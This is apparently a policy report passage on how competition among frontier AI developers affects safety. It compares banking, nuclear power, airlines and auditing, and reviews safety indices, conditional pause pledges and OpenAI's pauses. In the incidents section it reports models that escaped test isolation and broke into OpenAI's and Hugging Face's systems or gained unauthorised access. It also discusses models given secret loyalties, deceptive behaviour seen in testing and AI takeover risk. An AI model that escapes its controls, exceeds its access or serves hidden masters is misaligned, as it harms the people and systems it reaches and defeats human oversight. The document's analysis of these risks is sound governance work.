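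Governments restrict access too. In the summer of 2026 Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Such limits exist because a model good at finding software flaws is as useful to attackers as to the people fixing those flaws. Konwinski accepts that misuse is a serious danger, but he argues that safety in medicine and aviation improved because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that secrecy prevents this.

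The number of frontier developers doesn't determine how many outside researchers can study their models, since one company could admit thousands and ten could all refuse. Competition helps mainly because a researcher turned away by one developer can ask another. A law could do more by requiring every frontier developer to give vetted researchers supervised access without handing over the weights. This would expose faults with much less risk of spreading dangerous abilities than sharing the weights would.

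Konwinski would go further and create a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He concedes it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would add an independent source of expertise, but if it published its strongest models, attackers would get them too.

### One Western AGI project or several

Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their work on AGI in a single project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought compares this with keeping several projects. It tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

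A single project would have no Western competitor to expose its wrongdoing or offer customers a better deal. It could keep its best systems for itself without losing business to a rival. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay far more attention to one project than to five.

Together, these changes would make a coup easier. A small group could have exclusive use of the most capable AI, and fewer independent institutions could resist that group. The group might also build secret loyalties into the models, so that they appeared to serve the public but obeyed the group when it mattered. Rival developers are among the few organisations with the skill to discover such loyalties, and a single project would have no rivals.

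Rules could limit the danger, for example by allowing the project only to train and test models, while many companies adapt them and sell access. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because the project could ignore them once it was powerful enough. A company with competitors has to keep its customers satisfied whatever the rules are.

The case for centralising is that Western developers wouldn't have to race each other, and the government could concentrate its best security on one organisation. Combining their computing power might also give the West a long enough lead over China to slow down when the work became dangerous. Forethought replies that China might speed up in response and try harder to steal the weights. If the West had centralised to beat China, it might also find it politically difficult to pause.

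Much of the disagreement comes from how likely people think it is that AI itself will take control. Suppose one project would cut this risk by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 8 percent should oppose the project, because it would cut that risk by only 2 points. Someone who puts the chance at 40 percent should support it, because it would cut the risk by 10 points. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent and acknowledges that many people put it higher. It also doubts that one project would reduce the risk of takeover much.

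Forethought's conclusion depends partly on governments being able to control the race between several companies. It called this "pretty feasible" in 2024, but two years later Congress still hasn't passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. That makes the case for centralising somewhat stronger, though a government that can't regulate several companies might also manage a single project badly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) examined having several governments develop AGI together, which might keep any one of them from controlling it alone.

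Like Goldstein and Salib, Forethought doubts that rising costs must lead to a single developer, since two developers can split the revenue if it is more than double the cost of training. It also suggests ways to stop the leading developer from pulling too far ahead, such as requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model.

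### From fifty developers to one

These effects don't grow evenly as the number of developers falls. The table assumes a regulator with 100 technical staff and a 2 percent yearly chance of theft at each developer, and both figures are invented. The third row uses the formula *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), which gives the number of independent forecasters equivalent to *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ*. By this kind of measure, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The table uses a *ρ* of 0.78, the middle of the range for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

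| | Fifty developers | Five | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's staff per developer | 2 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Yearly chance of at least one theft | 64% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Equivalent number of independent models | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Other suppliers if one has to stop | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Going from fifty developers to five brings most of the benefits for supervision and security. It reduces variety only slightly if models share most of their mistakes, and customers still have four other suppliers. The improvement in security is probably smaller than the table shows, because most of the fifty wouldn't have models worth stealing.

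Going from five frontier developers to two seems to do more harm than good. Regulators could assign fifty inspectors to each company instead of twenty, but twenty may already be enough to know a company well, so the extra thirty would add less than the first twenty did. A customer that lost one supplier would have only one left, and regulators could compare each developer with only one other. The two companies would also find it easier to resist a rule together. An approval system slow enough to bankrupt the weaker developers could reduce the number to two, but today's reporting and audit duties cost too little to do so.

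Going from two Western developers to one would end any race between them, which may be very valuable. The security benefit is doubtful. If attackers who had divided their efforts among five developers all targeted the only one left, and raised its yearly risk of theft from 2 to 10 percent, a theft would be about as likely as with five. The change would also remove the only other supplier and the last rival able to expose a secret loyalty. None of the three bills before Congress would create a single project, so the government would have to decide on one separately.

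## Competition and safety in other industries

Economists have measured how safety changed in banking, nuclear power, air travel and product testing when competition rose. Some banks took more risks and some vehicle inspectors became more lenient, but airlines and nuclear plants seem to have stayed at least as safe as before. None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, so the reasons for the different results matter more than the number of studies on each side.

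### Banks with less to lose

A bank that faces little competition can expect years of high profits, which its owners lose if it fails. Economists call the present value of these expected profits the bank's charter value. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had reduced charter values in the United States, and that banks responded by taking more risk and holding less capital.

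Suppose a bank's owners have $10 million of their own money in it and can take a gamble with even odds of gaining $15 million or losing $40 million. On average the gamble loses $12.5 million. But the owners can lose only their $10 million, and deposit insurance covers the other $30 million. If the bank has no charter value, the gamble gains them $2.5 million on average, so they take it. If they also stand to lose future profits worth $20 million, the gamble costs them $7.5 million on average, so they turn it down. American banks all paid the same rate for deposit insurance at the time, however risky they were.

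Keeley tested the idea using data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies. Those with higher charter values held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Later events fit the theory less well. *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) found that charter values hit a low around 1990, when many banks were failing, and then recovered. By the end of 2003, nearly every bank company in the sample was worth more on the stock market than the equity on its books. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed within five years, so a valuable charter doesn't stop a bank from taking risks it fails to recognise.

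*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) has stronger evidence of cause and effect. In the late nineteenth century, opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people took twice the capital required in a smaller town. Carlson and colleagues used this rule to compare otherwise similar towns. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy did better, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. Federal deposit insurance didn't exist yet, so it can't have caused the difference.

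That result is awkward for critics of safety mandates. The capital rule made it more expensive to start a competitor, as they fear a mandate will. The banks it protected were safer, but the towns had less credit as a result.

### When high interest rates make borrowers reckless

Keeley's theory concerns the risks a bank chooses, but a bank's safety also depends on its borrowers. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló argued that a bank with few competitors charges borrowers higher interest, which leads them to choose riskier projects.

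In a hypothetical example, a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safer one has a 98 percent chance of paying $125, the riskier one has a 92 percent chance of paying $126, and either pays nothing if it fails. At 4 percent interest, the safer project leaves the business $20.58 on average and the riskier one $20.24. At 20 percent, the safer project leaves $4.90 and the riskier one $5.52, so the business chooses the riskier one. The bank still collects more on average at the higher rate, $110.40 instead of $101.92.

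Boyd and de Nicoló assumed that a bank's loans all succeed or fail together. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, dropped that assumption. If loans fail at different times, the interest from good loans can cover the losses on bad ones, but competition reduces that interest. The table shows the difference for a bank that makes 100 of these loans, owes its depositors $10,100 and has no other money.

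| Interest rate | Chance that one loan fails | Chance that the bank fails if all loans fail together | Chance that the bank fails if loans fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 9% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | 32% |

At a loan interest rate of 9 percent, borrowers prefer the safer project, and the bank can survive seven failed loans. At 4 percent, three failed loans ruin it. If loans fail independently, competition therefore first makes the bank safer by improving its borrowers' choices, then makes it much more fragile by removing the interest income that covers its losses. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that this can produce a U-shaped relation between the number of banks and the risk of bank failure.

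Studies of actual banks have supported each side. In *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007), Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal examined about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. These are correlations, and troubled markets may become concentrated because weaker banks have already closed. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability. Overall, the estimates showed little relation between the two.

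### Fewer crises and larger bailouts

*Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) examined 47 banking crises across 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. Crises were less likely in countries with more concentrated banking systems. But they were also less likely in countries with fewer restrictions on opening a bank, which suggests that a concentrated market can still be competitive.

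The public can pay more for bank failures even when they happen less often. Suppose ten small banks each have a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, and closing one costs the deposit insurer $2 billion. A bank fails every five years on average, at an average cost of $0.4 billion a year. If the ten merge into two large banks, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, a bank fails every fifty years on average. But the government can't let half the banking system close, so it spends $50 billion on a rescue, and the average cost rises to $1 billion a year.

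A large bank can also become less careful when lenders expect the government to rescue it, because they stop charging it more for taking risks. Governments find it hard to keep promises not to rescue banks. Furlong and Kwan found signs that by 2003 investors expected fewer rescues of the largest American banks than before, but the government rescued several of them in 2008.

Having fewer AI developers could likewise make accidents rarer but costlier, if a government felt unable to suspend one that critical services relied on.

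### Nuclear plants after their sale

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some officials worried that the new owners would neglect safety. Under the old system, regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs, so an idle reactor did little damage to its owner's profits.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. The sold reactors' safety improved, on measures that included fires, unplanned shutdowns and serious enforcement actions. They also generated more electricity, so the improvement didn't come from running less. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman called the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare, but said they held up under different methods of analysis.

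Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the earlier data and methods and found a much smaller and less significant reduction in unplanned shutdowns. So the evidence that market pricing improved safety is weak, but it does not support the original fear that safety would get worse.

One reason is that many safety problems also stop a reactor from selling power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses nearly $1 million in sales each day it is shut, so its owner has good reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. The owner's financial incentive to prevent a meltdown is incomplete, because federal law limits how much the owner would have to pay for the damage. The studies can't show whether the risk of a meltdown changed, since none happened.

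The sales exposed reactors to market prices, but they also concentrated ownership. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, while the largest buyers assembled fleets and could apply what they learned at one plant to the others. Hausman's results can't separate the effect of market prices from that of more experienced owners.

### Airlines with thin profits

Until 1978 the US government set air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed on service. Rose describes a worry that their good safety record depended on this arrangement. Congress then let airlines set their own fares, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to enforce safety rules, and accident rates kept falling.

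That trend could hide harm to safety at individual airlines, since better aircraft and training were making every airline safer. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly at the smaller ones. Competition may therefore have made the least profitable airlines less safe than they would otherwise have been, even as flying became safer overall.

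A later study by Peter Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU, where he worked. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target, and every 10 percent deviation in either direction went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Madsen suspects that managers who can just reach a target make small cuts without thinking of them as safety decisions. In his data, struggling airlines were safer than those nearly on target, although according to Rose they should have been more dangerous. Regulators may watch struggling airlines more closely, which would help explain the difference.

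### Inspectors who need customers

Competition did the most obvious damage where companies sold the safety check itself. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

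The state limited what garages could charge, so they had little room to compete on price. They could attract drivers by being lenient instead, for example by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's. This helped drivers pass the test but exposed other people to more pollution. Bennett and colleagues also found evidence that new garages used leniency to win their first customers.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared ratings as Fitch grew. Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and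 predicted defaults less accurately.

Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, accounted for this and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Stronger regulation reduced the temptation to win business with generous ratings. The evidence from ratings is therefore much less settled than the evidence from garages.

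### Who should choose an AI developer's auditor

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is like a driver choosing a garage, but with far more bargaining power. A garage has thousands of customers and can lose one without much harm. If five auditors compete for five frontier developers, each has one client on average, and an auditor that gives its client a failing result may have no business left. A sixth auditor would give developers one more place to seek a lenient result.

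This is a serious objection to Andrew Freedman's call for a competitive market of independent verifiers, if developers choose their own verifiers. Competition could still help if a regulator assigned the auditors and paid them from a fund that all developers contributed to. Auditors would then compete for work from the regulator, which wants to know about problems.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this kind of reform on factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment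 would achieve without the repeat measurements.

Licensing could also give auditors something like a charter value. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year in profit and expects to keep its licence for ten years. If it passed a dangerous model to keep a client worth $1 million a year, it would risk losing up to $50 million. Open entry would reduce those profits and weaken the incentive to refuse. But the licence protects the public only if the regulator finds bad audits and revokes licences over them. Two dominant rating agencies had large profits to lose, yet they gave their highest ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

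In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) modelled when dishonest practices can survive in a market and found that many small firms can stay honest if they respond to new competitors by specialising. An auditor known for testing biological risks, for example, might keep clients without being lenient. But there are so few frontier developers that there may not be enough work for many specialists.

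### Why the results differ

The industries differ in whether customers can judge safety, who pays when something goes wrong, and who enforces a minimum standard.

| Industry | Can customers judge safety? | Who bears the loss? | Who enforces a minimum? | Apparent effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Poorly, and insured depositors needn't try | Owners up to their capital, then insurers and the public | Government examiners | Disputed, with good historical evidence of more risk |
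| Nuclear plants | No | Owners for shutdowns, the public for much of a meltdown | Government inspectors | Little change or some improvement |
| Airlines | Mostly after accidents | Passengers and the airline | Government inspectors | No rise in accidents overall |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want leniency | People who breathe the air | The competing garages | More cars passed |
| Credit ratings | Investors can, slowly, but issuers pay | Investors | Weak regulation until after 2008 | Disputed |

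Customers' ability to judge quality explains only part of how competition affects safety. Nuclear reactors stayed safe even though people who buy electricity know nothing about the reactor that produced it. Competition between garages made vehicle tests worse because drivers know which garages are lenient. Customers' ability to judge quality helps only when they are also the people who would be harmed.

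Legal minimums don't by themselves determine whether competition harms safety. New York's pollution limits applied to every car, but the garages enforcing them depended on drivers for business. Inspectors of nuclear plants and airlines don't lose income when they find a fault, and the owners of those plants and airlines lose money from many small failures long before a disaster. Bank examiners are independent too, but a bank's risky loans can look profitable for years, so neither the owners nor the examiners get such an early warning.

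Catastrophic AI risk fits these conditions poorly. Most of the victims wouldn't be customers, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay. Small failures don't necessarily cost a developer money either. A nuclear plant loses revenue when a faulty pump shuts down its reactor, but a developer can still sell a model that showed deceptive behavior in testing.

Legislators have more direct control over whether a regulator enforces a minimum safety standard than over the other conditions. The American state laws now in force set no limit on the risk a model may pose. The EU's duty to reduce serious risks is closer to a minimum standard, though it leaves much of the judgement to the developer. The evidence from these industries gives little reason to expect that adding frontier developers would reduce catastrophic risk if no regulator enforces a minimum. Nuclear power and aviation suggest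 that competition might do little harm when a regulator does.

Aviation's standards came from decades of investigating crashes. AI regulators can't wait for a series of catastrophes to learn what to require. They could study near misses instead, as nuclear regulators study unplanned shutdowns, but they would need developers to report failures that harmed nobody.

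## How competition has affected AI developers' safety practices

Leading AI developers score higher on independent safety ratings than the companies trailing them. If leading a market makes developers careful, that is an argument for a mandate that protects the leaders. But those leaders have weakened their promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous, and some have made those promises depend on what their rivals do.

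### Whether the leaders are safer

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risk, grades the main developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts relied on public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

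| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | F | No |
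| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated | F | F | No |

The five American developers rank in the same order on safety as on revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when Meta and xAI were tied. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders would match, so this is probably not chance. But the rankings don't match if developers are ranked by users instead of revenue, because Anthropic had the fewest of the five. Anthropic also had the top safety score in December 2025, before it led the market, so its lead can't have made it careful. Its safety reputation may instead have increased its revenue, if banks and hospitals prefer cautious suppliers.

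The last column of the table comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores in the index, so some of their low grades may be due to not responding. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the top four companies stay in the same order when the information-sharing grade is excluded and the other five are averaged. However, a company that discloses little will tend to lose marks in those five areas too.

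Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about customers such as banks, but criminals can also download the models and won't add safety controls. The Future of Life Institute remarks that Europe's leading developer came last even though Europe leads in AI regulation. The ranking is a poor test of the AI Act, because the European Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August, two months after evidence collection for the index ended.

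Testing the models directly avoids the problem of disclosure. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

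Google can afford almost any safeguard, so cost is unlikely to explain its result. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that developers already use. A mandate based on that standard would require Google and xAI to do only what their competitors have already done.

Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that a newer tracker found large differences in how models behave when they act on their own as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Most open-weight models come from companies behind the frontier, so it is hard to tell whether their developers took less care because they were behind or whether open-weight models are harder to make safe.

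Chinese developers' practices have been changing since the index closed. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on using the Kimi models for cyberattacks. The leading American developers took similar precautions earlier, which suggests that some followers adopt them once their own models become dangerous enough. Official Chinese testing may not show how common such precautions are. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by a government research institute that invites companies to register, so a developer expecting a bad result can presumably choose not to.

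The gap between leaders and followers is also narrowest in existential safety, where a failure could do the most damage. This category covers plans for keeping control of far more capable AI, and no company scored above D+ in it. In May, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Promises that depend on rivals

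In April 2025, OpenAI announced a revision of its safety framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew immediate criticism.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for changing the company's safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change to its own safeguards, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety."

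The reasoning behind the clause is sound in one case, when a rival's equally capable model helps anyone who asks. If 100 people want help building a weapon, all 100 can already get it from the rival, so OpenAI's refusals don't protect anyone.

Suppose the rival's safeguards stop half of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 90 percent, and that each model's failures are independent of the other's. People who try both models would succeed 55 percent of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 60 percent, it would still be more careful than its rival, but the success rate would rise to 70 percent. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether that condition is met.

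The clause makes much less sense for accidents. If a rival's model might escape its developer's control, loosening the controls on OpenAI's model creates a second possible source of disaster. Yet the clause covers AI that improves itself, as well as weapons and hacking. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

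By June 2026 this kind of conditional promise had spread. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some cited competitors' conduct. The institute traces Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework. Google, however, extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) and models used only inside the company. Anthropic's weakened policy still earned the highest framework grade of the nine companies assessed, a B−.

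Competition should strain a developer's promise to stop even if its rivals don't more than any other safety commitment. But it doesn't explain every change in developers' safety practices. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying the harm didn't meet its definition of severe, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also moved towards automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, with slower expert investigations to check them. Competition may be one reason releases have become more frequent, though even a company without rivals would want cheaper tests.

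Those four companies and xAI were also writing fuller safety frameworks while legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices met California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The four companies expanded the frameworks that the law was about to require while cutting back something it didn't require, in roughly the same period and against the same rivals.

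That is some of the best available evidence that a mandate can protect a safety practice from competition. But writing a document burdens a company far less than pausing does, so companies might have dropped the pause pledges first whatever the law required. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the fuller frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

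### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking, at which a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 text called for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards. It also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

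On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company slowed Astra's release and paused some of its other model work. Four days before the disclosure, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

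OpenAI slowed down just after its closest rival publicly declined to. A simple account of racing wouldn't predict that, although the slowdown may not have set OpenAI back much, because Astra came out in early September, about two weeks after the announcement.

Competition for staff may have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior safety or ethics staff. Freedman also thought that how long such restraint lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned.

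In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

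These episodes are good evidence that a frontier developer will stop for a week or two after a frightening failure of its own. The old pledges promised something closer to stopping for six months because of a danger not yet observed, and the episodes are much weaker evidence that a developer would do that.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives who increasingly see a race they can't safely slow alone. The article quotes three researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon wrote of the two companies, on resigning from Anthropic in September, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but believed it was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough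 to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Slowing down together is not easy for developers either. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October Altman went through three proposals the industry had discussed with OpenAI's staff. It predicts that the company will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

### The "Race to the Top"

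Amodei believes that competition can also raise safety standards, a process he calls the "Race to the Top." He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

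Amodei gives no figures for how often this happens, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may never adopt it. But OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets the company loosen its safeguards in response to a careless rival, also contains written evidence of copying from more careful ones. OpenAI acknowledges in one footnote that two of its main safety reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and in another it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

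However, copying a reporting format takes little effort. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees is harder, because they can see what the company would prefer to hide. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals, and the evaluators had started work by November. The White House accord signed on 29 September encouraged similar steps across the industry. If OpenAI and Google now admit evaluators too, it will be hard to tell whether they were following Anthropic or the government.

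Amodei concedes that a leading company has more power to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Recruits can put pressure on a company only if they have somewhere else to go, so the mechanism needs at least two serious employers. It therefore doesn't support protecting a single leader from competition, however careful that leader has been so far.

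### Incidents at the leading companies

Developers with high grades still had serious incidents in 2026. In July, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after staff accidentally left the models connected to the internet. According to Axios, every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents.

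This does not show that the leaders are less careful. Suppose a leader runs 1,000 tests a month on models capable of breaking out, and each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. A follower runs 100 such tests a month, each with a 3 in 10,000 chance. The leader's risk per test is a third of the follower's, but it can expect more than three times as many escapes. The leader is the bigger danger to the public in this example because the total number of escapes matters more to the public than the rate per test.

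Incident counts also depend on who reports them. In September OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly disclosing serious incidents, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that other companies lacked one too. Journalists and officials watch the leading companies most closely, so an escape at a smaller company is more likely to stay secret.

### What would show that competition was the cause

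The effect of competition on safety practices can't yet be separated from the effects of other pressures on the same few companies. In the summer of 2026, the leading American developers all faced more dangerous models, a new federal review process and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make a company rush for revenue or try harder to avoid scandal. If both companies changed their safety practices that August, any of these pressures could be the reason.

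A company's stated reasons for changing its safety practices don't prove that competition was or wasn't the cause. A developer may blame a rival when it wants to drop an expensive promise, or describe a pause as leadership when it paused because its systems were unsafe.

A better test would track the same safety practices before and after a rival's release. Suppose a developer that earns most of its money from coding tools tests each model for 60 days. After a rival launches a better coding model, the developer tests its next one for 40 days. Over the same period, a company that makes its money from advertising cuts its testing from 60 days to 55. The coding developer's cut is 15 days larger, and that difference is an estimate of competition's effect, because industry-wide events should have affected both companies.

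Testing time alone could be a misleading measure, since automated tests might work as well in fewer days. Researchers would also need to measure results at every release, for example with FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to break a model's safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its competitor clause, which would give researchers an exact date on which to look for a change.

The small number of companies would still be a problem. If testing time typically varies by 20 days from one model to the next and competition shortens it by 10, a simple comparison needs about 64 releases under strong competitive pressure and 64 under weak to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Five developers with six releases a year each would take more than four years to produce those 128 releases.

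Researchers could make a second comparison using laws, which take effect on known dates and require some practices but not others. For instance, they could check whether developers reduce outside testing after a rival's launch when it is voluntary, but maintain it once it is compulsory. This would test whether a mandate makes safety practices less sensitive to competition, which matters more for policy than whether leading developers currently have better safety practices than those behind them.
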